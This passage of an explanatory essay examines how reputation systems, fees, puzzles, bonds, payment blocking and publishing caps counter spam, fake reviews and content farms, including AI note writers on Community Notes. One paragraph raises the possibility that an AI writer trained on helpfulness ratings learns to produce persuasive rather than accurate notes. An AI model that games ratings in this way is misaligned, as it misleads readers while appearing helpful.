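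With permanent names, players can punish anyone who cheated in the last round, and almost everyone cooperates. With free names, a cheat can come back as a newcomer, so the others can't afford to treat newcomers well. Cooperation survives if newcomers "pay their dues", which in the model means that they cooperate while established players cheat them. This makes starting again expensive for cheats, but honest newcomers pay the same price. If a fraction α of players leave each round and newcomers replace them, the average payoff is about

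1 − α/(2 − α).

When new names are free, players therefore lose about 5 percent of the possible gains if a tenth of them leave each round, and 14 percent if a quarter do. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does much better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes.

In one reported case, an online support group for parents of premature babies discovered an impostor. Some members stopped posting, and others agreed to let a coordinator verify that they were parents. The suspicion put off some newcomers who had done nothing wrong.

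New publishers may have to sell many articles at a low price before they can charge full price. Suppose readers pay only 3 for each of the first few articles under any new name. Each of these articles costs a cheat who returns under a new name 12 in lost income. One low-priced article would be enough to deter cheating if readers always caught it, but eight are needed if they catch it only one time in ten. An honest newcomer would lose 56 on those eight articles and have to sell 12 more at full price to earn it back.

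Friedman and Resnick suggest giving each person one permanent pseudonym per community, an early version of the personhood credentials that Adler and colleagues later proposed. This would not stop publishers from buying someone else's reputation, as content farms do when they take over abandoned web addresses.

### Marketplace ratings

Shoppers' ratings mostly measure satisfaction. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) tested how much a good record is worth to a seller. One of the researchers, John Swanson, sold vintage postcards and had positive ratings from more than 2,000 buyers. He prepared 200 matched pairs of lots and randomly chose which lot in each pair to sell under his established name and which under one of seven new ones. Buyers were willing to pay about 8 percent more to the established seller, although the true premium could be anything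 from zero to nearly 20 percent.

The 8 percent premium is about $1.20 on a $15 lot. A seller who takes the money and sends nothing gains at most $15, so the premium is enough to keep sellers honest if they expect at least 13 more such sales and their buyers always complain, but it would not pay for original reporting.

In a second experiment, the researchers left one or two complaints against some of the new seller names. The complaints made no detectable difference to what buyers would pay, though the test covered only 35 pairs. Buyers had reason to care, because in eBay sales from 1999, sellers with short, unblemished records caused problems in 0.7 percent of sales, compared with 2.5 percent for those with one earlier neutral or negative rating. But eBay's item page showed only the number of positive ratings minus negative ones, so buyers had to click to see the complaints.

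Sellers can also buy good ratings. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers in private Facebook groups. A typical recruit bought the product, left a five-star review and got a refund. Since the purchase was real, Amazon marked the review as verified. Average ratings rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and weekly sales rose from about 16 units to 20.

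After sellers stopped recruiting fake reviews, the share of one-star reviews for their products rose by about 70 percent, and the newest products did worst. This suggests that sellers were not mainly using fake reviews to get good new products noticed, a use that might do little harm. Amazon deleted 43 percent of these products' reviews, typically 53 days after they appeared. The typical recruiting campaign lasted only six days, so sellers had often benefited before the reviews were deleted.

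A language model would save these sellers very little, because the main cost of a fake verified review is the refund. A model helps more where anyone can post a review without buying. In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) looked for this effect in 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews of businesses from 2023 and 2024. They compared verified and unverified reviews in the week before and the week after OpenAI released a model or cut its prices. Relative to verified reviews, the share of unverified reviews with one star rose by 0.34 percentage points, and the share with five stars fell by 0.46 points. Model releases, rather than price cuts, accounted for most of the change.

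Lerman and colleagues suspect that companies were using AI to attack their rivals. Their evidence is indirect, since they didn't identify any AI-written reviews. They also found no significant change in the average number of reviews or in how similar the texts were. Angry customers may have found it easier to write a complaint, and Trustpilot's filters may have caught more fake praise than fake criticism.

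The best evidence that a review is fake may lie outside its text, where better writing can't hide it. A researcher told Nautilus that sellers have to buy fake reviews from a fairly small pool of people, so their products share an unusual number of reviewers.

### Wikipedia's sources and editors

Wikipedia's editors judge a claim mainly by whether a reliable published source supports it. They keep a public list of sources whose reliability they have debated, and in 2017 they decided that articles should generally not cite the Daily Mail. An article can meet this standard and still be wrong if its sources are wrong, but the approach has worked well enough. When the journal Nature had experts compare 42 science articles in 2005, they found about four errors per article in Wikipedia and three in Encyclopaedia Britannica. Britannica disputed the comparison.

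Editors have reputations too, because anyone can read the full history of an account's edits. On English Wikipedia, a new account usually has to be four days old and have made ten edits before it can create an article directly. Only accounts that are at least 30 days old and have made 500 edits can edit articles on some of the most disputed subjects. These requirements are dues in Friedman and Resnick's sense, except that newcomers meet them by doing useful work.

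People still get around the rules with multiple accounts. In 2015, administrators blocked 381 accounts belonging to a group that wrote promotional articles for money. Language models make such schemes easier because they can produce hundreds of harmless-looking edits to build up an account's record, and then an article with convincing references. An editor can quickly spot a reference that doesn't exist, but has to read a real book to find out whether it supports the claim.

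Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff ran AI detectors on English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024. The detectors, set to flag 1 percent of articles from before ChatGPT, flagged about 5 percent of the new ones as AI-generated. Some of the flagged articles promoted a business or a political view. Administrators were first allowed to delete unreviewed machine-written articles immediately a year after the articles in the study were created, so the results provide a baseline for judging that rule but can't show whether it works.

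Stricter quality control has probably driven some good editors away from Wikipedia. Halfaker and colleagues found in 2013 that as editors came to rely on automated tools to reject bad edits, well-meaning newcomers had more of their work rejected and were less likely to stay.

### Agreement across opposed raters

Community Notes, on the social network X, lets volunteers propose short corrections to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note, and X displays it under the post only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide. X's algorithm instead models each rating roughly as

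average + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

The algorithm estimates all of these from past ratings. Suppose 90 left-leaning and 10 right-leaning people rate two notes. Everyone on the left and nobody on the right likes the first note, while three-quarters of each side like the second. The first note wins a majority vote, 90 percent to 75 percent. But the algorithm attributes the first note's support to slant, so its quality score is closer to 50 percent, the midpoint between the two sides, while the second note's score stays near 75 percent.

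Community Notes measures agreement rather than accuracy, although the two often coincide. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found 97 percent of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. Agreement may be a poorer guide where both sides share a mistake, or where one side rejects a well-supported fact.

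*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,078 posts from 2023 for which someone had proposed a note, and compared each post that received a note with a weighted average of similar posts that did not. A note cut reposts after it appeared by 46 percent, but cut total reposts over the post's life by only 12 percent, because most sharing had already happened.

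| Time before the note appeared | Fall in later reposts | Fall in all reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 50% | 25% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44% | 12% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 39% | 4% |
| More than 47 hours | 6% | 0.1% |

Another study, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024), estimated that notes cut later reposts by 62 percent and would have prevented 53 percent of all reposts if every note had appeared by the second hour. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points out that the same researchers found no effect on engagement in a separate analysis. Delay could explain the difference, since a note can strongly affect the people who see it but appear too late to change total engagement much.

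X began accepting notes from AI writers in September 2025. Under the plan set out in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), AI and people both write notes, but only people rate them. Ratings were already in short supply. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the American think tank R Street, found that most notes from the first seven months never got a verdict, either because they had too few ratings or because only one political side supported them. X displayed 18 percent of AI notes and 9 percent of human ones. Notes that did get a verdict typically waited about six hours, whether AI or people wrote them.

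Large numbers of easily produced notes could have used up the volunteers' time, so X requires each AI writer to pass automatic tests on 50 notes before it can publish. Its daily limit then depends on its success rate, which is the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by the number with enough ratings to count. A writer with a rate of 10 percent can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20 percent can submit 500. A writer that mass-produces bad notes therefore lowers its own limit.

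The limits seem to protect volunteers' time. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes for X's owner, report that their own AI writer produced 52 percent of the notes X displayed in June 2026 while using 22 percent of the ratings. The total number of displayed notes rose 86 percent in about a year. For 42 percent of the posts with a displayed note, only AI had proposed notes.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI note writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all found the AI notes more helpful on average, though the advantage was smallest on the right. They also considered the AI notes more neutral in language and better sourced.

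None of this shows that the AI notes are more accurate. X's entry tests check that links work, that notes are not abusive, and that a model predicts people will find them helpful. X's own AI writer also compares images in a post with those in the cited source, but its developers trained one of its models on what people had found helpful. In Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, so an AI writer trained only on ratings could learn to write convincing notes instead of correct ones. Professional fact-checkers could test for this by grading the accuracy of a random sample of displayed notes without knowing who wrote them.

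Text that takes little effort to produce is less useful for manipulating the ratings. A group from one political side can't by itself get a note displayed, so it would need accounts whose past ratings make them look like opponents. Blocking a note may be easier. In simulations published in 2025, Truong and colleagues found that a coordinated minority of 5 to 20 percent of raters could keep targeted helpful notes from appearing.

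Relying on a few AI writers is also risky because an error in one system can spread across thousands of notes. According to the publication Indicator, eight AI contributors wrote half of all displayed notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Indicator also reported that the number of people writing notes each month fell 8.4 percent in 2025. But R Street found that the number of human notes held fairly steady through March 2026, so AI had not visibly driven volunteers away by then.

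The AI writers also depend on paid reporters and fact-checkers. R Street found that the AI writers often cite Reuters, the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes.

### Ratings of news outlets

Rating a whole outlet takes much less work than checking every article. NewsGuard, the company that tested chatbots on the Pravda network's claims, has journalists score news sites out of 100 using nine criteria. These cover both accuracy, such as whether a site repeatedly publishes false content, and process, such as whether it corrects errors and discloses who owns it.

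Experts mostly agree on which outlets are reliable. In 2023, Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings covering more than 11,000 sites and found that the sets matched closely. The public's views are similar. In a 2019 study by Pennycook and Rand, Americans rated their trust in 60 news sites. When the researchers gave Democrats and Republicans equal weight, the average ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

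NewsGuard's reliability ratings of news sites seem to have little effect on what most people read. In 2022 Aslett and colleagues reported an experiment in which they asked randomly chosen Americans to install a browser extension that displayed the ratings beside links. On average, the quality of the news they read did not change, but it improved among the people who had been reading the most unreliable news.

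Republican politicians accuse NewsGuard of bias against conservative outlets, which the company denies. In June 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission approved a merger of two advertising groups on the condition that they not steer clients' advertising away from publishers because of the publishers' politics. Agreement among experts can't show whether NewsGuard is biased, since the experts may share the same bias. The politically balanced survey is better evidence, because both Republicans and Democrats trusted mainstream outlets more than highly partisan or fake ones.

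An unreliable site can easily imitate the signs of good process, because a language model can write a corrections policy and biographies of invented journalists in seconds. Raters can expose such a site if they investigate it, but they can't investigate thousands of new ones. The rating a site gets before anyone examines it therefore matters a great deal.

### Accurate newcomers

The public judges news outlets well partly because it distrusts unfamiliar names. When Pennycook and Rand counted ratings only from people who knew an outlet, the crowd's judgment became much less accurate. Most unfamiliar sites on their list deserved the distrust, but people would have distrusted a careful new site too. Fakes may increase the disadvantage for new sites by drawing readers towards established names, as in the Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment.

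Some protection for established sources is unavoidable as long as publishers can easily adopt new names. Without it, a reputation system would have to trust every new site, including those opened by publishers already discredited under other names. Search engines have a similar problem with PageRank, since new pages have had little time to attract links.

Better checking can reduce the loss a newcomer takes while building a reputation. In the publishing example, a newcomer had to sell eight articles at a loss because readers caught only one cheat in ten. If readers caught half, the newcomer would have to sell only two articles at a loss, and the total loss would fall from 56 to 14. A search engine or rating company could therefore help accurate newcomers by checking a random sample of their articles early, instead of waiting until the newcomers are famous.

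AI writers on Community Notes can build a record quickly because volunteers often judge a note within hours. Of the 65 accounts that began X's entry tests, only five failed a quality check, though many others never published. News is harder to judge. An investigation like the one into North Carolina's probation system may take months to confirm or refute, and a new publisher has to pay its reporters in the meantime.

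## Does it help to make mass publishing more expensive?

A small charge per item would hardly affect someone who sends a few, but it could ruin a business that depends on sending millions. The pharmacy campaign that Kanich and colleagues observed sent 348 million emails and would have taken in $2,732. A charge of a thousandth of a cent per email would have cost the spammers more than that, while someone who sends 40 emails a day would pay 15 cents a year.

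Such a small charge is enough only because each of those emails earned almost nothing. A personalised phishing email costs $0.03 to produce and is worth about $0.32 to the attacker if it arrives, based on figures from Heiding and colleagues and the click rate that Czybik and colleagues measured. A charge would have to reach $0.29 to make it unprofitable, which would cost someone who sends 40 emails a day more than $4,000 a year. If a filter already blocked 90 percent of these emails, a charge of a fifth of a cent would be enough, which fits Eaton and colleagues' finding that prices and filters complement each other.

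Charging people to publish web pages is harder than charging them to send email, because a mail provider can refuse an email that arrives without payment, but anyone can put a page on their own server. A company that the publisher needs, such as a publishing platform or an advertising network, has to impose the charge.

### Computational postage

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed requiring senders to spend computing time, rather than money, on each message. The sender's computer solves a puzzle based on the message, the time and the recipient's address, and the recipient's mail program discards any message without a correct answer. Each recipient requires a separate answer, so a sender with a million recipients must solve a million puzzles.

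The puzzle has to be slow to solve but quick to check. One of Dwork and Naor's examples is to find a square root in arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by a prime. If the prime is 23, then 6 is a square root of 13, because 6 × 6 is 36, which leaves a remainder of 13. Checking an answer takes one multiplication, but finding one takes about a thousand if the prime is 1,024 bits (about 300 digits) long.

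Dwork and Naor also made allowances for honest senders. Recipients could exempt their friends and the mailing lists they had joined. Conference organisers could pay a fee to an authority that had a secret shortcut for solving the puzzles.

In *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*, Dwork, Goldberg and Naor give the example of a puzzle that takes 10 seconds to solve for each message, which would limit a computer to 8,640 messages a day. But spammers can use other people's computers. The 40,864 infected machines that Kanich and colleagues checked against a blacklist could have solved 348 million such puzzles in about a day.

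Laurie and Clayton, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be in 2004. They first assumed that spammers buy their own computers, and that each computer costs $1 a day to run and must make $1 a day in profit. If advertisers pay a tenth of a cent per message, a limit of 2,000 messages a day per computer would just let spammers reach that target. They then calculated a second limit, assuming that spammers control a million infected computers and that the aim is to cut spam to 1 percent of legitimate mail. They compared both limits with one day's mail from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider.

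| | Spammers buy computers | Spammers use a million infected ones |
|---|---|---|
| Emails allowed per computer per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Time to solve each puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Honest customers who send too many in a day | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| Honest customers who send too many in an hour | 5% | 13% |

The average computer sent only about 60 emails a day, not counting mailing lists, but some honest customers sent far more. The hourly figures are worse because an infected computer can solve puzzles all night, while many people turn on their computers shortly before writing an email.

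These percentages assume that senders must solve a puzzle for every email. Exempting known correspondents would spare many honest senders, but a spammer who infects a computer could often exploit the exemptions that its owner's friends have granted. CircleID reports that Dwork herself agreed that hijacked computers made the idea unusable. It also describes Camp and Liu's proposal to combine puzzles with a reputation system, because a computer sending email for the first time is more than 95 percent likely to be sending spam. This combination would help established senders, but the few honest newcomers would presumably face the hardest puzzles.

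### Sender fees and refundable bonds

A company called Goodmail vetted bulk senders and charged them to attach a token to each of their emails. The fee was initially about $2.50 per thousand emails, according to Multichannel Merchant, which is more than 80 times the price Rao and Reiley give for sending spam through a botnet. AOL, Yahoo and several American cable companies delivered these emails straight to the inbox with their images showing, and Goodmail shared the fee with them, according to Word to the Wise (2007).

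Because Goodmail's fee was voluntary, it was a costly signal of quality and did not make spam more expensive. The signal was worth only what honest senders would lose without it. In *Goodmail Shutting Down*, Atkins (2011) argues that most honest senders' mail already reached the inbox, and recalls that some firms were reluctant to use the service even when it was free. Yahoo's deal with Goodmail ended in early 2010. Netimperative reports that a buyer then withdrew at the last minute, and Goodmail closed in February 2011.

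A compulsory fee would have put more pressure on spammers, but also on honest bulk senders. At Goodmail's price, a weekly newsletter with 100,000 subscribers would cost $13,000 a year to send. The digital-rights group EFF feared that charities would have to pay or see their mail go undelivered. A mail provider that takes a share of the fee also has a reason to deliver unpaid mail badly, though AOL and Yahoo promised to keep their free lists of approved senders.

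Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, proposed a refundable charge called an attention bond. To send a message, a stranger deposits a sum chosen by the recipient, who reads the message and then either keeps the money or returns it. The table uses invented values to compare a bond of 2 with a tax of 2 that goes to the government and with a perfect filter, which blocks every message the recipient would rather not get.

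| Message | Worth to sender | Worth to recipient | Perfect filter | Tax of 2 | Bond of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note from a lost friend | 1 | 10 | Arrives | Never sent | Arrives; recipient returns the bond |
| Well-aimed advertisement | 5 | −1 | Blocked | Arrives; recipient loses 1 | Arrives; recipient keeps the bond and gains 1 |
| Ordinary spam | 0.1 | −1 | Blocked | Never sent | Never sent |
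| Fraud | 50 | −100 | Blocked | Arrives; recipient loses 100 | Arrives; recipient keeps the bond and loses 98 |

In the advertisement example, the sender gains enough to compensate the recipient, which is why Loder and colleagues think a bond can sometimes do better than even a perfect filter. But a bond deters fraud no better than a tax does, and the friend has to trust the recipient to return the money. Loder and colleagues acknowledge that recipients might demand too much in order to take more of the sender's gain.

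In *Attention Bonds* (2008), on the blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice, the internet expert John Levine raised practical objections to having email senders put down a deposit, or bond, that recipients could keep. Fraudsters could trick people into emailing them and then keep the deposits. If one email in a hundred carried a bond, the system would have to handle about a thousand times as many payments as PayPal did. A two-dollar bond might be much of a week's spending money for someone at an internet café in Nepal, who might not have a bank account to pay it from.

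Fees and bonds could not easily spread from one provider to the next. If one provider requires money from strangers while its rivals don't, its users miss messages that users of other providers receive. A filter, by contrast, can benefit a provider's users right away, even if no other provider installs one.

### Do expensive text messages prove the point?

Rao and Reiley compare text message spam in the United States and China. In the United States, where a text cost about $0.10, less than 1 percent of texts were spam. In China, where texts were much cheaper, the share was near 30 percent by one estimate. At $0.10 each, the 348 million pharmacy emails would have cost $34.8 million.

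The comparison supports the idea that price deters spam, but the two countries also differed in other ways. American law lets people sue companies that send automated texts without consent. Phone companies can identify and disconnect customers who send spam, but those in China may have been less willing to do so if bulk texts were a good source of income. Bulk senders may also have paid less than the advertised price. In addition, a single estimate of 30 percent is weak evidence.

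A price change within one country would be a better test. American phone plans now commonly include unlimited texts, and text scams have become a serious problem. People reported losing $470 million to them in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission. That fits the price explanation too, although internet messaging and organised fraud also grew over the same years.

### Cutting off spammers' income

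Blocking a spammer's income cuts profit, as raising the cost of sending does, but without charging anyone else. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed an earlier study in which the researchers tried to place 120 orders with shops advertised in spam, to find out where the money went. Banks approved 76 of the orders. Just three banks handled payments for the shops behind more than 95 percent of the spam in that earlier study.

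Shops that sell counterfeit pills need a bank to take card payments, but few banks want them as customers. Those that accept them often hold back a tenth of a shop's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines. A spammer can replace a lost web address in minutes for a few dollars, but a shop that loses its bank may lose hundreds of thousands of dollars in held-back revenue and need weeks to find another bank.

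From 2011, Visa tightened its rules and companies began to complain systematically about counterfeits. A company would buy a fake version of its own product, the card network would trace the payment to a bank, and the bank would have to close the shop's account or risk a fine. McCoy and colleagues followed 40 networks of online shops for about two years and placed 429 successful orders. After a complaint, the shop's account nearly always disappeared within 30 days. The table shows what happened the next time the researchers tried to buy from the same network.

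| Accounts that disappeared | Next order went through the same bank | Through a new bank | No later order succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacies, no complaint (141) | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Pharmacies, after a complaint (32) | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Software sellers, no complaint (44) | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Software sellers, after a complaint (16) | 13% | 50% | 38% |

Complaints forced most sellers to change banks, but only the software sellers became clearly more likely to stop taking payments. That result is based on six accounts, but messages on underground forums support it. A large software company had pursued every seller and each new account they opened, and one forum member wrote that all the software networks had closed. But two survived by removing that company's products and continuing to sell counterfeits of other brands.

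Pharmacies adapted better. Some asked customers for identity documents to keep out investigators, which also put off real buyers. One marketer said only about a tenth of orders now went through. Others disguised their sales as cosmetics or groceries; by the end of the study, nearly 70 percent of pharmacy payments carried a false category. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) describes specialist firms that later emerged to keep card payments open for counterfeit sellers. Payment blocking can therefore badly damage a trade, but only while somebody keeps making test purchases.

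Blocking payments also gives card companies power over lawful businesses. *Internet Payment Blockades* (Bridy, 2015) explains that after brand owners failed to get binding rules from legislators or courts, pressure from the US government led the card networks to cooperate voluntarily. In 2010, Visa and Mastercard stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which had published secret US documents, although no court had convicted it of a crime.

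### Could advertisers starve content farms?

Content farms usually earn money from advertising, so an advertising network could cut off their income, as banks can for counterfeit pharmacies. Advertisers often don't know where their money goes, because software buys space on thousands of sites at once. In a 2024 paper in Nature, *Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash*, Ahmad, Sen and colleagues found that companies using this software were about ten times as likely to have their ads appear on misinformation sites as companies that did not. In 2023, NewsGuard found ads for 141 major brands on AI-written news sites, and Google had supplied more than 90 percent of the ads.

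Advertisers can spend less on "made for advertising" sites, which exist mainly to show as many ads as possible, when they check where their money goes. In 2023 the Association of National Advertisers, an American trade body, examined $123 million of automated ad spending by 21 companies and found that about 15 percent of the money and 21 percent of the ads had gone to such sites. By the association's 2024 study, the share of the money had fallen to about 6 percent. These companies had volunteered to have their spending examined, so others may waste more. Not all of these sites are inaccurate or machine-written.

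In the 2023 figures, an ad on one of these sites also cost about a third less than an ad elsewhere, which may explain why the sites attract advertisers. An advertiser who pays for the number of ads shown will see the lower price as a bargain.

Lower advertising rates alone will not stop a publisher who uses a language model. As with Google's Panda penalty, the producers with the lowest costs give up only when they lose almost all their income.

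Closing a publisher's advertising account comes closer to that. The 18 machine-written sites with 290,000 posts shared one Google account, so Google could have cut off that income for all of them at once. But advertising is easier to replace than card payments, since a site can join a less careful ad network, sell links or promote its owner's products. Closing the account would also do little to a propaganda site that a government pays for.

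Advertisers who buy space only on a short list of approved sites avoid most content farms, but they also exclude honest sites that no one has reviewed because they are too small. A new local newspaper could lose advertising because of content farms it has no connection to.

### Limits on how much people can publish

A cap allows the first few items for free and forbids the rest. On October 1, 2026, arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before formal review, began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. arXiv called the cap a stopgap response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, reaching 40,363 in September, and volunteer moderators were seeing more papers with little substance. Times Higher Education reported that submissions rose to 42,152 in October, a record at the time.

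That record does not show that the cap failed. If submissions double in two years, they grow by nearly 3 percent a month, so the October total would have been about 41,500 papers with no change in policy. The actual total was about 600 higher, a difference that ordinary monthly variation, such as the timing of conference deadlines, could easily explain. Without the cap, the total might have been higher still.

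The total can also hide a real effect. Suppose 1,000 people had been submitting five papers each a month. Limiting them to two would remove 3,000 papers, about 7 percent of September's total, and normal growth would replace those within three months. Tracking the people who used to submit three or more papers a month would be more informative. If their co-authors began submitting as these people cut back, the co-authors were probably submitting the papers for them. The cap applies to the person who submits a paper, so a team of five could still post ten a month. Since the aim was to protect moderators, arXiv could also measure how long moderators spend on each paper and how many they reject.

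In September 2023, Amazon limited authors on its self-publishing service to three new books a day. Hardly any honest author would notice the limit, but one account can still publish more than 1,000 books a year. The limit stops someone from uploading thousands of books in a weekend, which may give Amazon time to spot the account.

The best-designed limit is probably the one X sets on AI writers for Community Notes. It lets a writer publish more as volunteers find more of its notes helpful, whereas a fixed cap would restrict careful and careless writers equally.

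### Who pays and who escapes

| Measure | Who bears the cost | How cheats can avoid it | Honest people most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle for each email | Owner of the computer | Infected computers | Busy senders; people with slow computers |
| Fee for each email | Sender | Hacked accounts | Charities, newsletters and the poor |
| Refundable bond | Sender, if the recipient keeps it | Hacked accounts | People who cannot afford the deposit |
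| Blocking card payments | Seller and its bank | New accounts under a false description | Lawful but unpopular sellers |
| Withdrawing advertising | Publisher | New accounts and other networks | Small or new publishers |
| Cap on submissions | Anyone who wants to publish more | Extra accounts and willing co-authors | Unusually productive authors |

Charging for each item most hurts honest people who are poor or send a lot, and cheats can often make someone else pay. Caps on volume and cuts to advertising income are easier on the poor. For example, a volunteer who writes a few pages of local history without advertising loses nothing under either. Both measures depend on accounts being hard to replace, so they would work better with some form of the personhood credentials that Adler and colleagues describe.

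Advertising networks could also copy the banks and hold back a new publisher's income for a few months, which would make accounts more expensive to abandon. A content farm that kept opening new accounts would lose the withheld income each time Google caught it. An honest new site would eventually get its money, but it would have to pay its reporters while it waited.
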